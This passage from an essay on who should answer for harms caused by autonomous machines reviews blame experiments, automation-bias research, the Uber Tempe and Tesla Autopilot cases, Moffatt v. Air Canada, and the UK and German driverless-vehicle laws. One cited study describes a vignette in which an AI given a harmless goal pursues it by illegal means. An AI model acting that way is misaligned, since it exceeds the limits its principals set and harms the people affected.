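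When only one driver made a mistake, participants put most of the blame on that driver, whether human or machine. In the second study, a machine that wrongly swerved into a pedestrian scored 78, and a human who did the same scored 83. The results were different when the first driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second failed to step in. These are the average scores from the second study, with the cars that had only one driver for comparison:

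| Who drives | Who monitors | Car or its maker | Person in the car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | Nobody | 36 | 76 |
| Human | Machine | 49 | 73 |
| Machine | Human | 60 | 70 |
| Machine | Nobody | 76 | 33 |

When a machine drove into a pedestrian, its blame score fell from 76 to 60 if a human was supposed to be monitoring it, even though the machine made the same mistake. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient with carmakers after crashes in which both the human and the machine failed.

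If people blame a manufacturer less because a human monitor also failed, they might also blame it less when a human has signed for the machine. Manufacturers would then have an incentive to encourage their customers to sign, which is a reason to be careful with a blank check. But the human monitors in these stories had made a mistake, so the experiments don't show that a careful signer would have the same effect. The pattern also disappeared in the third study, where the drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five.

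The passenger in the last row had no control over the car and still scored 33. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may think passengers implicitly accept some responsibility by getting in. If so, the public already believes in something like vouching. Another possible explanation is that participants avoid the bottom of the scale. In the same study, the car or its maker scored 36 when a human driving an ordinary car hit someone, and a human driver who did nothing wrong scored 24 when the machine swerved. It is implausible that this driver had agreed to take the blame for a machine that overrode him.

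### How much blame the machine gets

*Guilty Artificial Minds* compared a robot with a person and a company. The 513 American participants read about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Then either a dry season left many people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed.

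Blame depended most on what Jarvis knew, which suggests that ordinary people apply something like the knowledge condition, even to a robot. Participants blamed the company about as much as the employee, but they blamed the robot less than either when people fell ill. Oddly, when the robot knew about the pollution, participants blamed it less if people fell ill than if nobody did.

Stuart and Kneer favor the explanation that after a serious harm people want to find a human who is really responsible, so they look past the robot. This would fit Danaher's prediction. However, participants were asked only about Jarvis, so the experiment can't show whether they had someone else in mind. Only about 43 people read each of the 12 versions of the story, and the difference between the robot that did harm and the robot that got lucky was only just statistically significant. It would be unwise to rely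 on that difference until someone repeats the experiment.

Other studies find that people do hold machines responsible to some extent. *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine* (Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues, 2024) found this in a representative sample of 1,653 Germans who judged medical diagnoses, so the tendency isn't limited to Americans who answer online surveys. But people can hold a machine responsible without thinking of it as a person. Participants in a study of driving assistants, reported in *Held responsible, yet mere tools* (Dolan, 2023), gave the AI some responsibility while still regarding it mainly as a tool.

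Minjoo Joo found that people blamed AI systems more for real misdeeds when they thought the systems had more human-like minds, according to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024). That should worry anyone who wants to let public opinion decide who is responsible, since a company can give its software a name and a friendly voice without changing who designed it or who should have tested it.

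### Developers, hospitals and the people who set the goal

Most victims will also want to know about the humans involved. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total. In the first, 209 people read about an AI system that rejected a job applicant called Taylor. In the second, 406 people read about a patient, also called Taylor, who goes to hospital after three days of nausea and discomfort in her left arm. The hospital's AI system classes her as non-critical, and she waits eight hours. In one version a doctor then examines her and prescribes medication, and in the other she has a heart attack and dies.

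Taylor's death increased the blame that participants gave to the system, its developer and the hospital, with the largest increase for the hospital. Yet in both versions the hospital had used the same system and left her waiting for eight hours. This conflicts with Wolf's principle that equal recklessness deserves equal blame, so either the principle is wrong or many of the participants were. The experiment can't establish which. We can sympathise with people who react more strongly to a death and still think that a court should punish both hospitals equally.

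Lima and colleagues also tested whether explaining the system's decision affects blame. Some participants read that the system had given no reason, some that it had given an acceptable reason, such as Taylor's lack of medical conditions, and some that it had classed her as non-critical because she was a woman. The acceptable explanation had little or no effect on blame, while the sexist one increased blame for the developer and the hospital. This suggests that an explanation from the system isn't enough to make people blame the right human. But the explanations were only one sentence long, much less than an inquiry would produce, so the result doesn't show that explanations are useless to victims.

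Participants disagreed about whether it makes sense to blame a machine. Those who thought it made no sense gave the machine little blame, and the others blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans. An average score hides this disagreement, and a law based on the average would match neither group's view.

In the hospital study, participants also rated how responsible each party was for making sure the decision was correct. On a scale from 0 to 6, the hospital averaged 4.7, the developer 4.4 and the system 3.3. Nobody in the story had signed anything accepting these duties, so people seem to think they come with making or using a system. Kiener's account of strict answerability depends on such duties.

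*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) tested a story in which a person sets an AI a harmless goal and the AI pursues it by illegal means. Participants rated the AI higher than the human on causing the harm, on blame, on whether it could have foreseen the harm, and on how much the outcome depended on it. So when an agent breaks the law, people don't automatically treat the person who started it as the main culprit. But the human's lower ratings don't mean that participants considered the human blameless, or show whether they would want the human to explain what happened.

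In *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency*, Noh (2025) combined the results of many psychological experiments in a meta-analysis. Noh found that people often hold an AI system morally responsible without believing that it is conscious or has free will. They also hold its users, programmers and manufacturers responsible, even when they don't think those people's contributions were wrong.

These results seem to fit Kiener's abundance of responsible people better than Sparrow's gap. They don't refute Sparrow, who asks whether blaming someone would be fair and never denied that people would do it. It is also unclear whether participants who hold a careful programmer responsible mean that she deserves punishment or only that she should explain what she did and help repair the harm. Noh's view is closer to the second. According to EEJournal's *Pusan National University Study Reveals a Shared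 Responsibility*, Noh thinks that programmers, users and developers share a duty to monitor AI systems, correct them and, if necessary, disconnect them, even when nobody expected the harm.

### Whether people want blame or reasons

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked about different kinds of responsibility separately, which is more useful here than a single blame score. They drew on real cases from Broward County, Florida, where courts used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. In one survey, 200 Americans judged advice that a human or an AI program had given to a judge. In the other, 194 judged bail decisions that a human judge or an AI program had supposedly made alone. Each participant read descriptions of eight defendants and rated their agreement with statements such as that the adviser should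 justify the advice, deserved blame or should compensate those harmed.

Participants blamed humans and AI programs about equally. But blame and compensation received the lowest ratings of all, so participants mostly assigned little blame to either. They agreed most strongly that whoever gave the advice or made the decision should justify it. They asked this of human advisers only slightly more than of AI advisers, and equally of human and AI decision-makers.

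This gives some support to those who think answerability matters more to people than punishment. It may not extend to Sparrow's aircraft, because a mistaken bail decision is much less shocking than bombing surrendering soldiers. The participants were also younger and more liberal than Americans in general, and the survey didn't ask whether the court or the company behind the program should justify the decision. Someone who agrees that an AI program should justify itself might be satisfied with a printed list of reasons, or might want a human to defend them.

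### What a test of vouching would need

The characters in these stories had not promised to answer for the machine, so the results can't show whether victims or bystanders are more satisfied when someone volunteered beforehand. That is the question that matters most for the blank check.

In a simple test, participants could read about a delivery robot that kills a child although everyone had taken proper care. Four versions of the story would vary whether a person activates the robot and whether she promises beforehand to answer for it, two things that change together in Champagne and Tonkens's story about the mob. Each participant would then say whether the person deserves blame, whether she should go to prison, and whether she owes the parents an explanation.

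If a promise increases blame even for a careful activator, ordinary people agree with Champagne and Tonkens. If it only increases the demand for an explanation, they are closer to Kiener. Lima and colleagues calculated that they needed 67 people in each group to detect a medium-sized difference, so four groups would need at least 268. Testing whether a promise counts for more when it comes from the activator would require more people.

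Champagne and Tonkens suggested surveying serving officers on whether they would accept responsibility for autonomous weapons. The vignette studies are a poor substitute, because their participants judged other people's guilt and had nothing to lose. A survey of officers should describe a particular machine and a particular penalty. An officer might accept responsibility for an aircraft with a one in 10,000 chance of a wrongful attack if the penalty were loss of rank, but refuse if it were ten years in prison. Even then, the survey would probably overstate how many officers would accept in practice, because agreeing on an anonymous form carries no risk of punishment. Many refusals would be more informative than many acceptances, since an officer who refuses on a form is unlikely to accept before a real mission.

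### Expecting to explain a decision

Champagne and Tonkens believe that someone who has accepted blame in advance will be more careful. Psychologists have studied a milder version of this idea since the 1980s, usually by telling some participants that they will have to justify their judgments to another person.

In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions*, Tetlock (1983) had participants read the evidence in a murder case, with the evidence either for or against the defendant coming first. People normally give too much weight to what they read first. Participants who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict didn't make this mistake, but those who learned it only after reading the evidence did.

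*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews this research and concludes that people think more carefully and self-critically if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to answer for it. People who learn this only after committing themselves tend to look for ways to defend their decision. This supports arranging, before a machine starts, for someone to answer for it, rather than looking for a volunteer after a disaster. It doesn't show that the person has to volunteer, because participants in such experiments were told that they would have to explain themselves.

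The review also found that accountability works best when people don't know what their audience wants to hear, and when the audience is well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it. For example, an officer who knows that her general wants the new aircraft in the air by Friday may spend her time preparing reasons to fly it.

Another condition is a bigger problem for the blank check. People think more carefully when they expect to answer for how they reached a decision than when they expect to answer only for its outcome. Someone judged only on the outcome has a reason to stand by a failing decision in the hope that it eventually succeeds. A blank check makes the signer answer for the outcome, whereas Kiener's answerability is closer to answering for how the decision was reached.

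### Answering for an automated system

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated aid. This bias leads people to miss problems that the aid doesn't point out, or to follow its instructions even when better information contradicts them. Participants did a computer task that resembled flying an aircraft, with help from an aid that sometimes failed. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than those who didn't.

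This is probably the best experimental support for the claim that people supervise machines more carefully when they have to answer for them. But the participants weren't professional pilots and could check the aid against other instruments. Someone who signs for a learning system that nobody can interpret may have nothing to check it against.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automated systems and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, or careful pilots may tend to feel accountable. If the second explanation is right, asking for volunteers to sign might help an airline find its conscientious pilots, but pressing the others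 to sign wouldn't make them conscientious.

More recent evidence shows how much professionals can rely on a machine even in work that they are used to answering for. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The system's first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The researchers compared how often the radiologists gave the right answer:

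| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. No patient's treatment depended on the radiologists' answers, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The experiment also didn't compare radiologists who expected to justify their answers with others who didn't. Still, requiring a signature seems very unlikely to remove an effect this large, because the radiologists probably didn't realise they were relying on the system too much.

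### Harsher penalties

Having to explain an answer to a researcher for a few minutes is far milder than facing a prison sentence, and no researcher could ethically threaten participants with prison. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how people would behave under a blank check. A larger threat might make them much more careful, but it might also make them more concerned with protecting themselves.

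*Accountability Amplifies the Status Quo Effect When Change Creates Victims* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1994) provides some evidence for the second possibility. In its study of decisions about whether to allow a risky drug, people already tended to prefer the status quo, and having to justify the decision strengthened this tendency when a change would harm someone. This resembles the over-caution that Champagne and Tonkens worry about, and mild accountability was enough to produce it. An activator has a similar reason to hold back, because people will blame her for the patient a machine kills but may never hear of the patients it would have saved.

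Fear of punishment could also increase reliance on a machine. Suppose a radiologist disagrees with an AI system that has a good record. If she overrules it and is wrong, she has to explain why she ignored it, but if she follows it and it is wrong, she can say anyone would have trusted it. Following it therefore carries less risk of blame for her, even when she has noticed something on the scan that the system missed.

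### When nobody could do the job

Accountability can only make people more careful about things they are able to do. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He found that the policies assume people can do this, but the evidence suggests they mostly can't. He argues that such policies make matters worse by giving officials a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a human is checking it, and both the agency and the company that sold it can then blame that human when something goes wrong.

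Green reviewed policies and earlier research, so he didn't measure how well each of the 41 policies works in practice. Better training or displays might make oversight effective for some systems, but fear of the consequences won't help an overseer whose AI agent works faster than she can read.

Longo describes how this can happen inside an organisation. A principle such as meaningful human control becomes a procedure, and then an on-screen prompt that the operator has to confirm. The operator remains formally responsible but may no longer have any practical way to interrupt the system or question its interpretation of events. Because she expects a later review, she may concentrate on leaving a record that looks good.

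Green proposes that before a government agency relies on human oversight of an algorithm, it should have to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. The same requirement would improve arrangements in which a person agrees in advance to answer for a system. Before a hospital asks a radiologist to sign for an AI system, it could mix a dozen scans with known errors into her normal work and count how many she catches. If she catches only three, the hospital should change the job before it asks her to answer for the results.

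## Court cases and incidents in which someone had to answer

Court cases and accident investigations can show what happens to a real person held responsible for a machine, which experiments can't. The cases below are not a representative sample. They became known because someone died or because newspapers wanted to report on a well-known company's dispute. Harms that companies settled quietly or that victims never traced to a machine are missing, so the cases can show that an outcome happens but not how often.

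### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo. Rafaela Vasquez, who worked for Uber, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the software and to take over in an emergency, so she was in the loop in the control sense.

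*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, is the most detailed account. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a cyclist, and it never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. But Uber had designed it to brake hard only if that could prevent a crash, and otherwise relied on Vasquez to act. She was looking down until about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, with the car travelling at 39 mph.

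What she was looking at is in dispute. The NTSB concluded that it was her own phone, and records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that operators used to communicate with the software, but the tablet's data showed that she hadn't touched it around that time. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers later said that she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

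The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash. It determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software. It also found that failures by Uber and Arizona's transport department had contributed, and that Herzberg had contributed by crossing away from a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment.

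### What Uber had decided beforehand

The Volvo came with its own systems for warning the driver and braking in an emergency. Uber disabled these whenever its software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its systems on. In 17 of 20 variations the car missed Herzberg, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real systems might have done worse.

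In the autumn of 2017, Uber had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Before then, one operator watched the road while the other noted anything unusual on a laptop. Giving both tasks to one person allowed Uber to run more test cars. The NTSB pointed out that a second operator could have noticed a hazard, and that having a colleague in the car reminds the driver of her responsibilities.

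Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber checked video from cameras inside the cars, caught 18 operators using their phones, and dismissed nine of them. But it checked the video infrequently, usually after someone had reported a problem, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's videos before the crash. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber had given her an award for her performance a few months earlier.

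Uber's managers also knew that people cross roads where they shouldn't. They trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies as jaywalkers. But Uber did not change the software to predict that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk might cross the road until after the crash.

Herzberg's death is not a clear example of a responsibility gap, in which nobody is at fault and philosophers ask what justice requires. The authorities had to decide which of several faults to pursue. Vasquez could have braked and knew she wasn't allowed to use her phone. Uber's managers controlled how the car braked and how many people sat in it, and they had good reason to expect that an operator would stop paying attention. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place".

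### Who answered

Maricopa County, where Herzberg died, had previously worked with Uber, so its prosecutors passed the case to another county to avoid a conflict of interest. In a short letter in March 2019, that county's chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no explanation except that she had thoroughly reviewed the evidence. She recommended that an expert analyse the video to establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

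Because Uber was no longer a suspect, the conflict of interest had disappeared, and Polk sent the case back to Maricopa County prosecutors to consider charges. Polk decided not to charge Uber more than eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report. Prosecutors don't have to wait for accident investigators, whose standards differ from those of a criminal court, but the public learned that Uber would not face charges before the fullest account of its conduct was available.

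Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, due to end in July 2026. The offence was "undesignated", meaning it could count as a felony or a misdemeanour. According to MLex's *Driver in Uber autonomous vehicle pleads guilty in Arizona crash* (2023), the judge decided it would become a misdemeanour only if she completed her probation.

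At the sentencing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that a crash was bound to happen eventually because Uber had sent her out without a second employee. Both could be right, since an employee can neglect a simple duty even if her employer should have expected some employees to neglect it.

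Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona soon afterwards. The family received some form of repair, and the NTSB gave the public an explanation. Vasquez was the only person a court convicted. The NTSB says Uber decided to remove the second operator, but doesn't say which manager made the decision. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, there was no trial at which lawyers might have questioned that manager in public.

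The NTSB may have learned so much because of how it works. Its investigations have no opposing sides, it doesn't assign blame, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Uber took part in the investigation, told the investigators about its internal reviews and changed its practices. This fits Barnett's view that the threat of harsh penalties discourages people from revealing the truth. But a process that doesn't assign blame leaves condemnation to others, and in this case prosecutors pursued only the driver.

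### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez's case was still open when Champagne and Tonkens extended the blank check to all robots. The case is a well-known example in the work of the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people may wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had only limited control over an automated system. The term comes from the crumple zone that protects a car's driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

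One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, because they thought there was too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging, but had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Newspapers still reported that human error was mainly to blame, meaning the operators' errors and not those of the people who designed the control room.

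Operators don't always absorb the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in at least six cases. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose but indicated that it hadn't, so the technician delivered another. Patients and their families sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish gives two reasons why the technicians weren't blamed. They could tell that something was wrong only when patients felt pain. And the press reported the accidents almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

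Within days of the Tempe crash, television channels and websites were repeatedly showing a video of Vasquez, the driver, looking down and then gasping. The city's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, and didn't rule out charges against Vasquez. The NTSB's preliminary report, which described the failures in the software, didn't come out until two months after the crash.

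But Vasquez doesn't fit the concept perfectly. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to do their job with misleading instruments, whereas Vasquez had a clear view of Herzberg and a working brake pedal. According to Landsberg, Vasquez looked at her phone 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Blaming her wasn't a mistake in the way blaming a Therac-25 technician would have been.

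The NTSB describes Vasquez's behaviour both as deliberate distraction and as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that rarely fails. That her distraction was typical does not by itself excuse her, because a wrong can be both predictable and deliberate. A shopkeeper who leaves cash on the counter overnight can expect someone to steal it, but the thief is still guilty. The predictability does affect the responsibility of the people who could have foreseen her distraction. Uber's managers gave Vasquez a task that, according to the NTSB, people do very badly, and then removed the colleague who would have made it easier.

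Elish's concept is therefore most useful here for criticizing how the authorities distributed the blame, but it doesn't show that Vasquez deserved none. Elish says she is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, but she expects those perceptions to influence courts and official reports. The Tempe case alone can't establish that they did, since a prosecutor who had never seen the news might also have thought the evidence was stronger against Vasquez than against Uber.

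A "blank check", in which someone accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the car does, might not have helped. Investigators traced the car's failure to particular design decisions, so Champagne and Tonkens would probably say that it wasn't truly autonomous. If Uber had still required a blank check from whoever engaged the software, the operator would have had to answer, which is what happened anyway. If Uber had required one from the manager who approved testing with one operator, Herzberg's family would have known whom to question, and the manager might have thought harder about that decision.

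### Drivers who used Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot can keep a car in its lane and at a distance from the car in front, but Tesla requires the driver to supervise it. In December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad was using it in the Los Angeles area when his car left a freeway at 74 mph, ran a red light and hit another car, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. According to TRT World's *While Tesla driver's case ends, autopilot's ethical questions persist*, Aziz Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. He faced more than seven years in prison, but a judge sentenced him to probation. Another hearing was to decide how much he owed the families.

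Lorena Ochoa, Alcazar Lopez's wife, thought that both Aziz Riad and Tesla should face harsher consequences. She evidently didn't think that blaming one excused the other. The families sued both. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told TRT World that one could argue that Tesla's engineers should know that people will trust such systems too much. He suggested that Tesla restrict Autopilot to freeways, which might have prevented this crash, and do more to check that drivers are watching the road.

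Tesla has long maintained that responsibility stays with the driver. Elish notes that in 2015 the company proposed requiring drivers to approve each lane change with the turn signal. This resembles a very small form of vouching, because the driver authorises the manoeuvre just before the car performs it. But using the signal isn't a considered decision to accept blame, and a driver who does it hundreds of times a month is unlikely to think about it for long. The requirement gives her a little more control but also makes it easier to hold her responsible.

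In August 2025 a Miami jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67% of the fault for a fatal crash to the driver, George McGee, and 33% to Tesla. McGee was driving in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and tried to pick it up. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt. McGee settled separately with the plaintiffs.

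The jury valued the harm at about $129 million, of which Tesla's one-third share was about $43 million. It then added $200 million in punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, almost twice the full value of the harm, although the jury thought McGee was twice as much at fault as Tesla. Tesla said it would appeal.

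The verdict shows that a manufacturer can be held responsible even when the driver was careless, which the experiments by Awad and colleagues might lead one to doubt. The jury put most of the fault on the driver, as the participants in those experiments might have done. But it could also judge Tesla separately by awarding punitive damages, while the participants could only rate blame on a slider.

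The case also shows the limits of holding a company liable, since no Tesla engineer or executive had to pay or faced prison because of the verdict. But Tesla had to defend its design in front of a jury, which Uber never had to do over Herzberg's death.

### An airline and its chatbot

The harm in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* was much smaller. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. This was wrong, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

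Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". In 2024 the tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

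Air Canada was asking the tribunal to accept something like what Champagne and Tonkens call pretense, since its chatbot couldn't pay anyone or care about being wrong. The tribunal rejected the argument because Air Canada had put the chatbot on its website and customers could reasonably rely on it, whether or not anyone had vouched for it.

Moffatt got the money but little explanation, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Few people would think justice required more for a few hundred dollars. If a hospital's chatbot had given fatal advice about a medicine, the patient's family would have much more reason to want to know who had tested it.

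| Case | Who could control the machine | Who had agreed beforehand | Who answered | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Herzberg | Vasquez, by taking over; Uber, through its design and staffing | Vasquez had agreed to watch the road | Vasquez and Uber | Probation, a settlement and a public investigation |
| Aziz Riad | The driver; Tesla, through its design | Tesla required the driver to supervise | The driver, with lawsuits against both | Probation and a hearing on restitution |
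| Benavides | The driver; Tesla, through its design | Tesla required the driver to supervise | The driver and Tesla | A settlement, then compensation and punitive damages |
| Moffatt | Air Canada | Nobody | Air Canada | Compensation |

The drivers had accepted a duty to pay attention, but nobody in these cases appears to have agreed in advance to take the blame for whatever the machine did. The courts still held people and companies responsible by looking for carelessness, which they found in every case. It would have been much harder to convict Vasquez if she had been watching the road and had braked as soon as anyone could.

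### What carmakers have promised

Some carmakers have said in advance that they will answer for their cars. In October 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. The promise covers crashes that nobody has foreseen, but only while Volvo's technology is driving. The car that killed Herzberg was a Volvo, but the promise would not naturally have covered that crash, since Uber had installed the software and switched off Volvo's safety systems.

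In 2022 Mercedes-Benz said that it would accept legal responsibility for crashes that happened while its Drive Pilot system was driving. Drive Pilot lets the driver stop watching the road in certain conditions. In California and Nevada, it worked only on suitable freeways, in daylight and at up to 40 mph. The driver had to be ready to take over within about ten seconds of an alert, and a driver who ignored the alert could still be responsible for what followed.

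These promises mostly protect the customer. Mercedes allows a driver using Drive Pilot to read email, and has said it will not blame her for being distracted if the car hits someone, the way Uber's lawyers or prosecutors might have blamed a distracted operator. People the car injures may benefit less, because they could often sue the manufacturer anyway, and a statement to the press isn't a contract with them. They can still learn from the statement where to send their claims, and in some places they can now learn this from a statute.

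A company that promises to accept liability is agreeing to pay money, and it can spread the cost among its customers. If it sells 50,000 cars and expects ten crashes a year that cost $2 million each, adding $400 to the price of each car covers the expected cost for a year. A person who signs a blank check for blame risks prison, which she can't share with anyone. The company's ability to spread the cost is a good reason to prefer its promise when a victim needs money. But like Tom's insurer, the company could pay every claim without explaining what went wrong.

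The companies also chose conditions in which they could test their systems. A carmaker that limits its promise to slow traffic in daylight will answer only where it is fairly confident that little will go wrong, but a blank check is meant for machines that nobody can predict. The public would learn more about how much the company trusts its software if it extended the promise to icy roads at night.

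After Herzberg's death, Uber began to require each operator to sign its ban on phones as a separate policy. Operators had previously learned about the ban during training and from a booklet of policies, but had never signed it separately. By signing, an operator promises something within her power, so it is fair to hold her to it. But the signature probably matters less than Uber's other changes. Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounds an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

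### When nobody is in the driver's seat

A moral crumple zone needs a human near the machine, and many automated cars no longer carry an operator. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB opened an investigation and named Waymo and the local police as parties to it. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, began to examine whether there was a defect.

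Being a party to an NTSB investigation isn't an accusation. The parties to the Tempe investigation were Volvo, Uber and Arizona's transport department, not Vasquez. Unlike in Tempe, prosecutors had no operator to charge in Santa Monica, so anyone who wants to hold a person responsible has to look at the people who designed the car, tested it or decided to put it on the road. Having no operator protects workers like Vasquez, but it also removes the last person who might have braked.

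The blame could instead shift to people outside the car. Elish writes that Google publicised the accident records of its self-driving cars between 2015 and 2017 and attributed nearly all the accidents to human drivers. Many were rear-end collisions. Elish suggests that Google's cars may have driven more cautiously than other drivers expected, in which case both sides contributed. The NTSB's inquiry into Herzberg's death also examined what the pedestrian did wrong, but it recorded second by second what the software did as well. Without such a record, an injured pedestrian would have little chance of showing that the car had behaved in a way nobody could have anticipated.

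## Laws that name an answerable person in advance

A pedestrian hit by a driverless car has no driver to question or sue. Lawmakers can decide before any crash who must answer for it, and several have. Their laws differ in whom they name, whether that person has to agree, and whether the machine may run without anyone in the role. They also differ in what they require after a harm, which may be an explanation, compensation or punishment.

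### Britain's authorised companies

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to Champagne and Tonkens's rule that nobody should activate a machine until someone has vouched for it. The Act lets the government authorise a car as self-driving only if a company volunteers to be its "authorised self-driving entity". The company, which will usually be the carmaker or the software developer, must be of good repute and in good financial standing. It has general responsibility for making sure that the car continues to drive safely and legally.

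Some of these cars will carry a "user-in-charge", a person who could take the wheel but doesn't have to watch the road. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, she commits no offence. She loses this immunity if the car signals her to take over and she fails to do so in the time allowed. Rafaela Vasquez would not have had this immunity, because her job was to monitor the road, and a car that needs a person to monitor it doesn't count as self-driving under the Act. A carmaker therefore can't advertise a car as self-driving under the Act and also blame the person inside for not watching.

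Other vehicles will have nobody on board who can drive. A licensed operator has to oversee their journeys, and anyone who uses a vehicle on the road with neither a driver nor licensed oversight commits an offence. Someone who sends out a robot taxi without that oversight is guilty even if it hurts no one. Champagne and Tonkens need a similar rule for the person who starts a machine without vouching for it. The rule would punish her for starting the machine, whether or not she had agreed to anything.

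The Act calls anything the car does a "traffic infraction" if it would be an offence when done by a human driver. The regulator can then order the authorised company to correct the problem, fine it, or suspend the car's authorisation, but the company doesn't accept criminal blame for whatever the car does. This lets the state declare that a car drove illegally without finding a guilty driver. The Act keeps criminal punishment mainly for people's own misconduct, such as when a company gives the regulator false safety information or hides what it knows. That offence is more serious if someone dies as a result.

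Under an Act of 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates the victim when the car causes an accident, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The 2024 Act also provides for inspectors who investigate crashes without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does. If a robot taxi hit a cyclist, an insurer would compensate the cyclist, an inspector would find out what happened, and the regulator could penalise the company.

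Most of this is still untested. The authorisation scheme depends on further regulations, and the government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. How much a company has to explain to an injured person, rather than to the regulator, may depend on those regulations and on the inspectors.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021. Its Road Traffic Act requires the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, to provide a "technical supervisor" for each one. In Britain the responsible party is a company, but the German supervisor must be a human being. She must be able to switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres it proposes.

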